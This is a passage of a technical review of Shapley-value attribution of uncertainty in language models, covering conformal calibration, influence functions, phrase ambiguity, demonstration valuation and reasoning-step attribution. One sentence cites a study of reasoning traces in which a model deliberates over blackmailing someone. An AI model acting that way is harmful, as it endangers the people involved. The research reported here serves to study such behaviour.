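Li and colleagues choose their three thresholds using the framework in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which treats the choice as a series of statistical tests. Ordinary conformal prediction ranks the calibration questions by a single score and takes one threshold from that ranking, which doesn't work when three thresholds interact.

The user first lists a finite number of threshold settings and chooses the highest acceptable failure rate, α. For each setting, the procedure builds sets for the calibration questions and counts how many it fails to cover. It then tests the hypothesis that the setting's true failure rate is above α. The p-value is

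p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ number of failures),

where n is the number of calibration questions. This is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly α, and any higher rate would make it smaller still. A low p-value is therefore evidence that the setting is safe.

With 1,500 calibration questions and α = 0.3, a setting with a true failure rate of 30% would fail on 450 questions on average. A setting with 420 failures has a p-value of about 0.05. That might be enough for a single test, but among many settings some will do well by luck. The procedure corrects for this by limiting the probability of accepting even one unsafe setting to ε. One way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides ε by the number of settings. With 100 settings and ε = 0.2, the p-value must be at most 0.002, which means about 400 failures or fewer.

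Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the user can then choose any setting that passes, even if they reuse the calibration data to choose it. Li and colleagues choose the setting that gives the smallest sets on average. If no setting passes, the procedure returns no set.

Calibration guarantees, with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of calibration questions, that the failure rate on new questions from the same source is at most α. Li and colleagues use ε = 0.2 by default, so up to one calibration in five may produce thresholds with a failure rate above α.

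### Tests of the uncertainty sets

The experiments use two datasets of questions about images, in versions with written reasoning traces. CLEVR-Math contains simple arithmetic questions about pictures of coloured blocks, and ScienceQA contains school science questions. Li and colleagues set aside 1,500 training items from each dataset for calibration, which leaves 33,500 for training in CLEVR-Math and 612 in ScienceQA. They test LMM-R1, R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT, which have 3, 7 and 11 billion parameters, on 100 questions per dataset and repeat each experiment eight times.

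On both datasets, the average failure rate of LMM-R1 stayed below targets of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. R1-Onevision met targets of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on CLEVR-Math. The parameter ε limits how often the thresholds may miss the target. On CLEVR-Math, the proportion of trials that met the target was 0.875 at ε = 0.2, where 0.8 was required, and 0.5 at ε = 0.8, where 0.2 was required. This is a rough check, because with eight trials 0.875 is seven successes. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the average set only from 2.78 responses to 2.53.

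These targets are lenient. A target of 0.4 guarantees coverage for only 60% of questions, and a target of 0.8 for only 20%. Tan and colleagues report that a model with 2 billion parameters, before any training on the task, answered 82.4% of their CLEVR-Math test questions correctly with a single response. That figure comes from a different model and doesn't measure the quality of the trace, but it suggests that the questions are not too hard for a stricter target.

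At a target failure rate of 0.4 on CLEVR-Math, CoRAP's sets for LMM-R1 contained 2.76 responses on average, compared with 5.00 for the baseline, CP-Router. CP-Router also missed the target in several settings. The comparison favours CoRAP because Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed *CP-Router* for another purpose. It calibrates the probabilities of the options in a multiple-choice question, and passes the question to a reasoning model if more than one option remains plausible. Its guarantee covers only the answer, so it can miss a target that also requires an acceptable trace without violating that guarantee. The method of Quach and colleagues would be a closer comparison if it used the same test of trace and answer.

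### Dividing coverage among training examples

In the first stage of the attribution, the players are training examples. The value of a coalition S for one test question takes four steps to compute:

1. Train a model on the examples in S alone.
2. Choose new thresholds for this model using the calibration questions.
3. Build the model's uncertainty set for the test question.
4. Set v(S) to 1 if the set covers the question and to 0 if it doesn't.

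With no training examples, the model is the original one. The analysis uses only questions that this model fails to cover, so v(no players) is 0. If the model trained on all the examples covers the question, v(all players) is 1, and the Shapley values divide that 1 among the examples. Suppose coverage requires example A and either B or C. This is the glove game again, with A as the left glove, so A gets about 0.67 and B and C get about 0.17 each.

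The last step requires the test question's correct answer and its reference trace. A user with a new question has neither, so they cannot use the method to learn why the model is unsure. A developer can use it on labelled questions to find which training data made the model succeed. When the fully trained model also fails, there is no success to explain, so the shares sum to zero.

The second step makes the shares harder to interpret. For every coalition, the procedure searches for the smallest sets that keep the failure rate below α. If more training examples improve the model, the sets may therefore shrink without coverage increasing. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the failure rate stayed near its target of 0.6 as they varied the maximum number of responses. An example can improve the model overall but have a negative share for one question if the new thresholds stop the sampling before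 the right response appears.

A small coalition may also produce a model so weak that no threshold setting passes calibration. The procedure then returns no set, and v is undefined. Zero is the natural choice, but an example could then receive a share for helping the model pass calibration, regardless of its effect on the test question. Responses are also sampled randomly, so the same coalition can score 1 on one run and 0 on the next.

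Li and colleagues estimate the shares by permutation sampling with 256 random orders. They subtract a margin of error from each estimate to get a lower bound. The margin is wide enough that all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 75%. They rank the examples by lower bound and select from the top until the selected bounds add up to at least 1 − α. Under a further assumption, they prove that training on the selected examples is enough to control the failure rate.

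### From examples to reasoning steps

In the second stage, the players are the reasoning steps inside the selected examples. To evaluate a coalition of steps, the researchers delete every other step from those examples, train a model on what remains, and check coverage as in the first stage. They then estimate the steps' Shapley values and use them to rank and select steps, as they did with examples.

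Working in two stages greatly reduces the number of players. If each trace had five steps, the 33,500 training examples for CLEVR-Math would contain 167,500 steps, but two selected examples would contain only ten. However, the second stage cannot find an important step in an example that the first stage did not select.

The second stage is a separate game with its own total of up to 1, so the steps' shares do not add up to the share of the example that contains them, and shares from the two stages are not comparable. A step can have a larger share than any training example had in the first stage because the second stage divides its total among far fewer players.

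Deleting steps also leaves gaps. For example, a training trace might count nine objects, count three spheres, and then subtract. Without the first two steps, the model would train on a subtraction with unexplained numbers. A counting step may get a high share because it teaches the model to count, or because the rest of the trace makes no sense without it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe the same problem in judging steps, since each step depends on the ones before it.

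### Results of the attribution

Li and colleagues tested the attribution only on CLEVR-Math, with α = 0.5 and two of the three models. They compared the largest share their method found with the share of a randomly chosen player.

| Model | Top example | Random example | Top step | Random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMM-R1 | 0.433 | 0.042 | 0.739 | 0.020 |
| R1-Onevision | 0.356 | 0.021 | 0.589 | 0.006 |

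The large gap is weak evidence that the method finds the right examples. The shares sum to at most 1, so the average share among 100 examples is at most 0.01. Any method that gives one example a large share will beat a random choice by a wide margin, whether or not that example matters.

A second comparison is more informative. When Li and colleagues trained a model on the selected examples, the uncertainty set for the test question changed from excluding the correct answer to including it. Training on randomly chosen examples did not have this effect. But random choice was again the only baseline, because they knew of no earlier attribution method for reasoning models. A simple alternative would be to select the training questions most similar to the test question, and if that worked equally well, the Shapley calculation would add little.

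The example shares are also hard to reconcile with the selection rule. With 256 orders and 100 players, the margin of error for each share is about 0.23, so one example needs an estimated share of at least 0.73 to reach the required total of 0.5 alone. Two examples need a combined share of at least 0.96. Three need 1.19, which is impossible unless other examples have negative shares. If no shares are negative, the top example must have a share of at least 0.48, which is more than either average in the table. The experiments may have involved large negative shares or only a handful of players, or the researchers may have applied the rule differently. The step shares are easier to reconcile with the rule. With ten steps, the margin is about 0.19, so a step with a share of 0.739 reaches 0.5 alone.

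### Influence functions

Training a new model for every coalition would be far too slow, so Li and colleagues approximate the training with influence functions. These estimate how a model's parameters would change if a training example had slightly more weight. In the standard form,

θ(S) ≈ θ₀ − η H⁻¹ Σ g(j),

where θ₀ is the original set of parameters, g(j) is the gradient of the loss on example j, H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and η is a step size. The sum runs over the examples in S. After computing the gradients once, the user can add an example to a coalition by adding one more term. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

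Li and colleagues update only the model's output layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. In their timing tests on both datasets, this was much faster than retraining the whole model or using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. They do not compare the resulting shares with those from full retraining, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. It attributes this to errors in approximating the term containing H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the lack of a reliable link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour.

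Using only the output layer may also cause the effects of different examples to cancel out. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that this happens because different examples push the last layer in similar directions. In one of its tests, the average similarity between the gradients of different examples was 0.23 in the last layer and 0.035 in the first. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes the earlier paper's conclusion about which layer to use.

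The formula also changes the game whose payoff the Shapley values divide. Each example moves the parameters by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the coalition, so two identical examples move them twice as far as one. In real training, the second copy would usually add less because the model has already learned from the first. Examples can still interact in the approximate game because coverage is binary, but the approximation leaves out interactions that arise during training. Such overlap between examples is a main reason for using the Shapley value instead of leave-one-out.

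### Grouping the examples

The second shortcut reduces the number of players. Li and colleagues divide the training examples into groups and first treat each group as a single player. They look for one group that is enough for coverage, then estimate shares only for the examples inside it. In tests with 60 to 300 groups, the running time fell as the number of groups rose. If all 33,500 examples are used, 300 groups contain about 112 examples each.

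Grouping can change the examples' shares as well as the amount of computation. If ten similar examples are in ten different groups, and any one of them is enough for coverage, each has a share of 0.1 in the full game. Once the method selects one of those groups, the example inside it gets a share of 1 and the other nine get nothing. The shares then show only why the selected group was sufficient, not which training data mattered overall. If coverage instead needs two examples that are in different groups, no single group is enough.

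The later success is also less surprising because the group was selected for already producing coverage. A random set of examples was not screened this way, so a fairer baseline would choose at random from the selected group.

### The cost of recalibration

Li and colleagues give the following formula for the cost of explaining one test question without shortcuts:

m₁(n² + nK) + m₂(s² + sK) + |Λ|cK.

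Here n is the number of training examples and s is the number of steps in the selected examples. The two stages use m₁ and m₂ random orders, K is the maximum number of responses per question, |Λ| is the number of threshold settings, and c is the number of calibration questions. Each order in the first stage requires training n models on up to n examples each, which gives the term n². Each model then generates up to K responses to the test question, which gives nK. The second stage has the same structure. The last term is the computation needed for calibration.

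Influence functions replace n² with n and s² with s, after a fixed amount of computation for the gradients. With grouping, the formula for estimating the example shares becomes m₁K. This appears to omit a factor of g, the size of the group. Every order adds the examples in the selected group one at a time, so the formula should be m₁gK.

A larger omission is that every version of the formula includes the last term only once. The value function uses thresholds chosen separately for each coalition's model, so calibration has to happen once per coalition. With 1,500 calibration questions and up to 16 responses to each, evaluating one coalition can require 24,000 generated responses in addition to the 16 for the test question. Testing more threshold settings doesn't increase this number, because the procedure can apply every setting to the same stored responses.

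The table gives the estimated maximum number of responses for one test question with 256 orders, assuming no coalition evaluation is reused. It compares calibrating once with recalibrating for each coalition.

| Players | Coalition evaluations | Responses with one calibration | Responses with a calibration per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 33,500 training examples | 8.6 million | 137 million | 206 billion |
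| One group of 112 examples | 28,672 | 483,000 | 689 million |
| Ten reasoning steps | 2,560 | 65,000 | 61 million |

For the group of 112 examples, recalibration multiplies the number of responses by about 1,400. A cluster generating 1,000 responses per second would need eight days to explain one test question. Storing results would help most with the reasoning steps, because ten steps have only 1,024 coalitions, and evaluating each once would take about 25 million responses. Evaluating them all would also give the exact Shapley values for the game, apart from decoding noise.

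A smaller calibration set would further reduce the number of responses needed. In a separate test on ScienceQA, Li and colleagues varied the calibration set from 300 to 1,500 questions. The average failure rate stayed below the target of 0.3 at every size, although the rate varied more with fewer questions. With 300 questions, the group of 112 examples would still require about 138 million responses.

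If every coalition used the same thresholds, the formula for the computation required would be correct except for the group size. The shares would also be easier to interpret, since an example could affect coverage only by changing the model. But this value function would differ from the one Li and colleagues define. Thresholds chosen for one model do not guarantee a failure rate for another, and the proof that the selected examples are sufficient requires valid thresholds for every coalition.

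## Attributing uncertainty to phrases and examples in the prompt

Attributing uncertainty to parts of a prompt requires no retraining, because an analyst can change the prompt and rerun the model. The analyst still has to choose the units, such as phrases or examples, and decide what it means for one to be absent.

### Units and absence

The smallest unit is a token, and *TokenShapley* (2025) treats each token of a context passage as a player. Deleting a token often leaves broken text, so the result mixes the effect of lost information with the effect of bad grammar. Replacing the token with a placeholder preserves the sentence's structure, but the placeholder may also affect the model's output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) instead fills the gap with every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by its probability given the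 rest of the prompt. The token's score, a form of leave-one-out, is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the real prompt to its weighted average probability under these variants. A token that is easy to guess from the rest of the prompt usually scores near zero, because the average is close to the original probability.

Tokens can be too small to mean anything to a user. In one test, Llama 3.2 1B split the label "Passage" into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score because the model gave a higher probability to "entence", the ending of "Sentence". Replacing only that token produced the non-word "Passentence", yet the model's garbled response became coherent. The score identified a real problem with the prompt, but few users could have worked out what it was from "age".

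Phrases are easier for a user to act on than individual tokens. Averaging also works for phrases, but the average is over a phrase's possible readings instead of the whole vocabulary. Demonstrations need no averaging because an analyst can leave them out of the prompt.

### How ShaQ measures the uncertainty from each phrase

Lee and colleagues call their method for phrases ShaQ. It has five steps:

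1. A language model marks the ambiguous phrases in the question. It can also mark a gap where information is missing, as in "Who won the world cup?", which gives neither the sport nor the year.
2. For each phrase separately, a model writes up to three clarifications that exclude one another and would change the answer.
3. A model answers the question five times under every joint clarification, which combines one clarification of each phrase.
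4. A model clusters all the answers by meaning in a single pass, so that every coalition uses the same clusters.
5. For each coalition, the method averages the answer distributions over the clarifications of the absent phrases and computes the entropy of the result.

Two phrases with three clarifications each have nine joint clarifications and need 45 answers. The same 45 answers supply the entropy for every coalition.

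The value of a coalition S is

v(S) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | clarifications of S),

which is the mutual information between the answer and those clarifications. With every phrase in S, this is the input-induced uncertainty of the whole question, so the Shapley values divide that total among the phrases.

ShaQ computes H(answer) by pooling the model's answers to the clarified questions, and the model never answers the original question. If the model always takes "the bank" to be a financial institution, its answers to the original question might not vary at all, but ShaQ can still assign uncertainty to "the bank". ShaQ also gives every clarification equal weight. Suppose a phrase has two readings that lead to different answers, and 90% of users mean the first. The mutual information is 0.47 bits with the true weights and 1 bit with equal weights. The shares therefore describe how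 much the answer depends on the reading, which can differ from how unsure the model is.

Lee and colleagues treat this quantity as aleatoric uncertainty. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) object to earlier uses of that label, because aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible and a user can reduce this kind by clarifying the question. They would call it epistemic, along with any other uncertainty that an available action can reduce. They use the same formula for the reduction whether the added context is a clarification, a prompt template or a demonstration.

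### Why the shares cannot be negative

The averaging in step 5 ensures that no marginal contribution is negative. When phrase k joins coalition S, the answer distribution before it joins is the average of the distributions under k's clarifications:

p(y | c_S) = (1/m) Σ p(y | c_S, c_k),

where m is the number of clarifications of k and the sum runs over them. The entropy of an average of distributions is at least as large as the average of their entropies. For example, if one clarification always produces "yes" and the other always produces "no", each has zero entropy but their average has 1 bit. Clarifying a phrase therefore cannot raise the entropy on average.

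This would not hold if Lee and colleagues had queried the model separately for each coalition. A model's answers to a partly clarified question might not match the average of its answers to the fully clarified versions, so some estimated contributions could be negative.

The guarantee also means that sampling noise cannot push a share below zero, so noise tends to make small shares too large. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" at random whatever the clarification, so the true share is zero. With one phrase, three clarifications and five answers to each, ShaQ would report about 0.12 bits on average, because each set of five answers tends to be more one-sided than all fifteen together. A small positive share is therefore weak evidence that a phrase contributes to the model's uncertainty.

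### When the answer depends on two phrases jointly

Take the invented question "Is Birmingham in the same country as Cambridge?" Birmingham could be the city in England or the one in Alabama, and Cambridge could be in England or Massachusetts. If all four combinations are equally likely and the model knows its geography, the answers are:

| | Cambridge, England | Cambridge, Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
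| Birmingham, England | Yes | No |
| Birmingham, Alabama | No | Yes |

This is an exclusive-or, because changing either reading alone always reverses the answer. The pooled answers have 1 bit of entropy. Clarifying only Birmingham leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, so its value is 0, and the same is true of Cambridge. Clarifying both settles the answer, so its value is 1.

Whichever phrase is added first contributes 0 bits, and the other contributes 1 bit, so each phrase's Shapley value is 0.5 bits. Leave-one-out gives each phrase 1 bit, because removing either phrase restores all the uncertainty.

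Clarifying only one city removes no uncertainty, even though its Shapley value is 0.5 bits. In another question, two phrases could have the same Shapley values but each remove 0.5 bits independently. Someone choosing which phrase to clarify next would need the marginal contributions as well as the Shapley values.

### Independent clarifications and leave-one-out

ShaQ generates clarifications for each phrase independently of the others, so a phrase's leave-one-out value is never smaller than its Shapley value, as the following proof shows.

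Let Y be the answer, C_k the clarification of phrase k, C_S the clarifications of a coalition S without k, and D the clarifications of some other phrases outside S. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information that C_k shares with Y and D together in two ways:

I(C_k; Y, D | C_S) = I(C_k; D | C_S) + I(C_k; Y | C_S, D)

I(C_k; Y, D | C_S) = I(C_k; Y | C_S) + I(C_k; D | C_S, Y).

Independence makes I(C_k; D | C_S) zero, and I(C_k; D | C_S, Y) cannot be negative. Therefore

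I(C_k; Y | C_S, D) ≥ I(C_k; Y | C_S).

The right-hand side is k's marginal contribution to S, and the left-hand side is its contribution after more phrases have joined. A phrase's contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. Leave-one-out measures the contribution when a phrase joins last, which is the largest, so the Shapley value, an average over all joining orders, cannot exceed it. The inequality holds exactly for scores computed from ShaQ's pooled answers, because the method pairs every clarification of one phrase with every clarification of the others equally often.

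This result conflicts with Lee and colleagues' own argument for using Shapley values. They argue that identifying the man as a robber rules out a riverbank, so leave-one-out gives "the bank" too little credit. But ShaQ combines the robber with the riverbank as often as with the financial institution. Clarifying the man therefore never rules out a reading of "the bank", so the loss of credit they describe cannot occur.

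The numbers for their question, "Did he go there to make a deposit?", show the size of the effect. Suppose the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution. By symmetry, both phrases get the same score:

| Combinations of readings | Total (bits) | Shapley value of each phrase | Leave-one-out score of each phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally likely | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
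| Three, without the robber at a riverbank | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

Even without the implausible combination, leave-one-out gives each phrase more than its Shapley value, because the answer still depends on both phrases together. It gives too little credit when the readings are more closely tied. If each reading of one phrase fitted only one reading of the other, clarifying either phrase would settle both, so leave-one-out would give both zero. Lee and colleagues suggest that future work filter out inconsistent combinations. Such cases could then appear, but the clarifications would no longer be independent, so the proof would not apply.

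### Tests of ShaQ

Lee and colleagues used two datasets, AmbigQA and AmbiEnt, to test whether ShaQ gives ambiguous inputs higher scores than unambiguous ones. AmbigQA contains factual questions, some with several valid interpretations. AmbiEnt contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The main baseline, ICE, generates clarified versions of the whole question instead of clarifying each phrase. The table shows the probability that a method scores a random ambiguous input above a random unambiguous one, where guessing gives 0.5.

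| Test | Model | ICE | Leave-one-out | ShaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | GPT-4 | 0.607 | 0.504 | 0.658 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.646 | n/a | 0.636 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.634 | n/a | 0.642 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | n/a | 0.648 |
| AmbiEnt | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.554 | 0.490 | 0.777 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.507 | 0.532 | 0.720 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.386 | 0.765 |
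| AmbiEnt, two or more marked phrases | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.534 | 0.491 | 0.801 |
| AmbiEnt, two or more marked phrases | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.495 | 0.634 | 0.698 |
| AmbiEnt, two or more marked phrases | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.500 | 0.412 | 0.862 |

ShaQ has a large advantage on AmbiEnt and a small one on AmbigQA, where ICE is slightly better with GPT-5.4-mini. The AmbiEnt test has only 150 examples, and fewer still have several marked phrases. For AmbigQA questions with several marked phrases, Lee and colleagues report only the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With GPT-4, ShaQ scored 84.2, leave-one-out 82.5 and ICE 75.0. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ICE scored 80.7 and ShaQ 79.3.

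These results provide little evidence about the Shapley values themselves. The ShaQ score for an input is the sum of its phrases' shares, which by efficiency equals the mutual information between the answer and all the clarifications. This score can be computed without Shapley values, so the gain over ICE must come from how ShaQ finds and clarifies the phrases. A variant that uses only the largest share depends on how the total is divided among the phrases, and its results on the full test sets were similar (0.642 on AmbigQA with GPT-4 and 0.778 on AmbiEnt with GPT-5.4-mini).

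The comparison with leave-one-out is also hard to interpret. For an input with one marked phrase, Shapley values and leave-one-out give the same score if they use the same answers. The wide gap on the full AmbiEnt set therefore suggests that the two methods differed in sampling or estimation too.

Neither benchmark records which phrases are ambiguous or how much uncertainty each causes. Lee and colleagues instead present selected examples. In one, the first step of ShaQ wrongly marked "about two weeks" as ambiguous, but the phrase received a low share of the uncertainty because clarifying it hardly changed the answers. They also applied the method to staged interviews between doctors and patients, using only the conversation up to each turn. The method marked "pretty dark" in a patient's description of phlegm, and the doctor next asked whether the phlegm contained blood. These examples show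 that the method can find useful phrases, but they don't establish how often it does.

In a more direct test, a language model played a user who rewrites an ambiguous AmbigQA question after seeing uncertainty scores. The baselines supplied scores for the whole question, while ShaQ also supplied a score for each phrase.

| Source of scores | Average reduction in entropy | Average words edited |
|---|---|---|
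| ShaQ | 0.039 | 5.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.033 | 6.5 |
| Deep Ensembles (answers with varied demonstrations) | −0.008 | 7.5 |
| ICE | −0.063 | 6.8 |

ShaQ needed the fewest edits, but it reduced entropy only slightly more than semantic entropy did. The reported averages imply that the test used just 33 questions. Only ShaQ gave the simulated user a list of ambiguous phrases, so the test cannot separate the benefit of the list from that of the Shapley values. A fairer baseline would supply the same phrases without scores, or with leave-one-out scores. The simulated user also did not know what the original questioner meant, so a rewrite could lower the entropy by choosing the wrong interpretation.

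### Valuing demonstrations

Xie and colleagues start with a prompt that contains only the instructions and append a few demonstrations, drawn at random from a pool, one at a time. After each addition, they measure the model's accuracy on a fixed set of development questions and credit the new demonstration with the change. A demonstration's DemoShapley value is its average credit over many random draws. A second version, Beta-DemoShapley, can give more weight to additions made when the prompt is still short. This suits prompts with few demonstrations, but the values may no longer sum to the total change in accuracy.

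The published algorithm also departs from the Shapley value by skipping any change below a threshold and leaving it out of the count used for the average. A demonstration that raises accuracy by 10 points in one order and has no effect in nine others would get a value of 10 points instead of 1. Skipping small changes saves updates and filters out noise, but it exaggerates rare effects.

DemoShapley values helped to choose demonstrations. When Xie and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the demonstrations with the highest values for classifying toxic text, it reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for those that leave-one-out ranked highest. With the lowest-ranked demonstrations, accuracy was 21.0% for DemoShapley and 40.7% for leave-one-out. In another test, they mislabeled ten of 100 demonstrations. With GPT-3.5 on toxic text, seven of the ten were among the 20 with the lowest DemoShapley values,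 but leave-one-out found six, so DemoShapley's extra computation made little difference there.

A correct demonstration can reduce accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed "can" to "can't" in film-review sentences such as "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed the label from positive to negative to match. As they replaced more of the 32 demonstrations with altered ones, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, sometimes below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. They suggest that the prompt led models to expect reversals of sentiment. A demonstration's value therefore depends on the other demonstrations and on the questions that follow, so a value measured in one setting may not apply in another.

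An example's similarity to the question is not a reliable substitute for measuring its value. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, studied a robot-control model that retrieves recorded demonstrations as context. They tested 60 random sets of five demonstrations per task and used regression to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to success. On new starting positions, the model succeeded in 66.4% of trials with the five highest-scoring demonstrations, 55.7% with the five most visually similar, and 55.5% with five random ones. The individual scores were noisy, with an average correlation of only 0.14 between estimates from two halves of the starting positions. The advantage disappeared when they chose ten of the 20 demonstrations instead of five.

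Testing each demonstration alone takes less compute. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) defines v as the log-probability of a known response and measures how much it changes when one demonstration is added to an empty prompt. This is the demonstration's marginal contribution when it joins first, the opposite extreme from leave-one-out. The method would give both phrases in the Birmingham question a value of zero. But for 200 responses with 15 possible demonstrations each, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with sampled Shapley values, while two halves of the Shapley sample had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. It needed 16 model runs per response instead of 301. KNN-Shapley, which uses only the similarity of texts and their quality ratings, had almost no correlation with the sampled values.

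### Replacing accuracy with entropy

These studies measure how much demonstrations contribute to correct answers or successful actions, not how much they reduce a model's uncertainty. Changing v from accuracy to entropy creates a different game. In an invented example, a question has two possible answers, and the prompt can include a helpful demonstration, a misleading one, both or neither.

| Demonstrations present | Probability of the correct answer | Entropy (bits) |
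|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Helpful | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Misleading | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.00 |

If v is the probability of the correct answer, the helpful demonstration has a Shapley value of 0.4 and the misleading one −0.4. If v is the reduction in entropy, each demonstration lowers entropy by 0.53 bits when added first and raises it by 0.53 bits when added second, so both have a value of zero. The entropy-based values therefore don't show which demonstration is helpful and which is misleading.

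*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) finds that demonstrations with wrong labels reduce accuracy, and attributes this to models copying the labels instead of choosing at random. Such demonstrations could make a model more certain as it becomes less accurate. However, lower entropy often accompanies higher accuracy. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), adding demonstrations lowered the entropy of answers on every task and model tested while accuracy improved.

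Computing entropy does not require correct answers, so an analyst can apply it to a user's actual question. The Shapley values would then show which demonstrations make the model's answers more or less consistent. An analyst who also has labelled questions could compute Shapley values for accuracy as well. A demonstration that lowers both entropy and accuracy would be a likely source of confident errors.

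### The order of demonstrations

The order of the demonstrations can matter almost as much as their choice. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, across several tasks and models. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when they reordered a set and 2.3 points when they replaced it. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations. The best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than an average random order on another. The group's position in the prompt may also matter. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) studies this by moving the group while keeping its internal order fixed.

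DemoShapley adds each new demonstration to the end of the prompt and averages over many orders. Each demonstration's contribution is therefore measured when it is the last one before the question. If its effect changes once others follow it, the method credits that change to the later demonstrations.

Suppose demonstration A alone reduces entropy by 0.6 bits and B alone by 0.4. Together they reduce it by 0.9 bits if A comes first and by 0.5 if B does. The appending method averages each demonstration's contributions in first and second place. A gets the average of 0.6 and 0.1, and B gets the average of 0.4 and 0.3, so both get 0.35. Their sum of 0.7 is the average reduction over the two prompt orders. If the analyst keeps A before B whenever both are included, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.35, which sum to the 0.9 bits of the actual prompt. Averaging over orders suits a developer who is choosing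 demonstrations to reuse in different prompts. To explain the uncertainty of one existing prompt, the analyst should keep its order fixed.

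## Attributing an answer to the steps of the model's own reasoning

The steps of a model's own reasoning trace can also be players in the Shapley calculation. In the step-level stage of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the steps belong to training examples, and removing one means training another model. To remove a step from the model's own trace, an analyst only has to change the text and run the same model again, although deciding what the changed text should be is harder.

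### Why reasoning steps are awkward players

Suppose a model has to work out how many pens a shop has left after selling 30 from 12 boxes of 8. It writes "12 × 8 = 96", then "96 − 30 = 66". One objection to using Shapley values here is that reasoning steps only make sense in one order. The analyst can keep the steps in each coalition in their written order, as with demonstrations. But one coalition still contains only the subtraction, and the model is unlikely to have written "96 − 30" without first calculating the 96.

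The later step also contains the result of the earlier one. If the analyst deletes the multiplication and keeps the subtraction, the answer is still 66, because the model can read it off the subtraction. The multiplication then looks unnecessary, even though the model needed it to write the subtraction. A step can therefore have a small effect on the answer when the later steps are held fixed, but a large effect through those steps.

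Analysts have three main ways to make a step absent:

| Operation | What happens to later steps | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the step | They stay as written | The trace has a gap that the model would not have left |
| Mask the step with a placeholder, or block the model's attention to it | They stay as written | The model has to process an unnatural input |
| Regenerate the step and everything after it | The model writes new ones | The new text may repeat the removed step |

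Unnatural edits can understate a step's influence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into traces in which a model was deciding whether to blackmail someone. They wrote some of the sentences by hand and obtained others by resampling the model at that point until it expressed the intended meaning. The handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the resampled ones, and they changed the final decision much less. The experiment used insertions, but deleting a step also produces text that the model might not have written.

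Regeneration avoids this problem but has two others. When a step is removed, the model often writes the same idea a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the rest of the trace. Regenerating a step also resamples every step after it. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that this can make an irrelevant early step seem important when only a later step matters.

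Shah's test case is a simulated process with three steps. Each of the first two goes wrong 30% of the time, and the process fails only if both do. The third step has no effect. In a run that failed, regenerating from the first step redraws both of the steps that matter and lowers the probability of failure by 0.91, from 1 to 0.09. Regenerating from the second step lowers it by 0.70, from 1 to 0.30. The two reductions sum to 1.61, although redrawing the whole run lowers the probability by only 0.91.

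Shah's Shapley version keeps the steps in a coalition fixed and redraws all the others. The coalition's value, v, is the resulting probability of failure. In the simulation, the exact shares are 0.455 for each of the first two steps and 0 for the third, and the method estimated them as 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. But the simulated steps are independent, whereas steps in a real trace can depend on earlier ones. A redrawn multiplication might give 86 while the subtraction that the analyst kept fixed still starts from 96, which would make the trace inconsistent.

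### How repeated steps share credit

Models often repeat themselves. In another invented trace for the pen question, step 2 only restates step 1:

1. 12 × 8 = 96.
2. So the shop starts with 96 pens.
3. Now subtract the 30 pens sold.

Let v be the reduction in the entropy of the answer when the model has to answer straight after the steps that are present.

| Steps present | Entropy (bits) | v |
|---|---|---|
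| None | 2.0 | 0 |
| Step 3 only | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Step 1, step 2 or both, without step 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Step 1, step 2 or both, with step 3 | 0 | 2.0 |

Whichever of steps 1 and 2 joins first supplies the figure of 96, and the other adds nothing. The table compares four ways of scoring the steps.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
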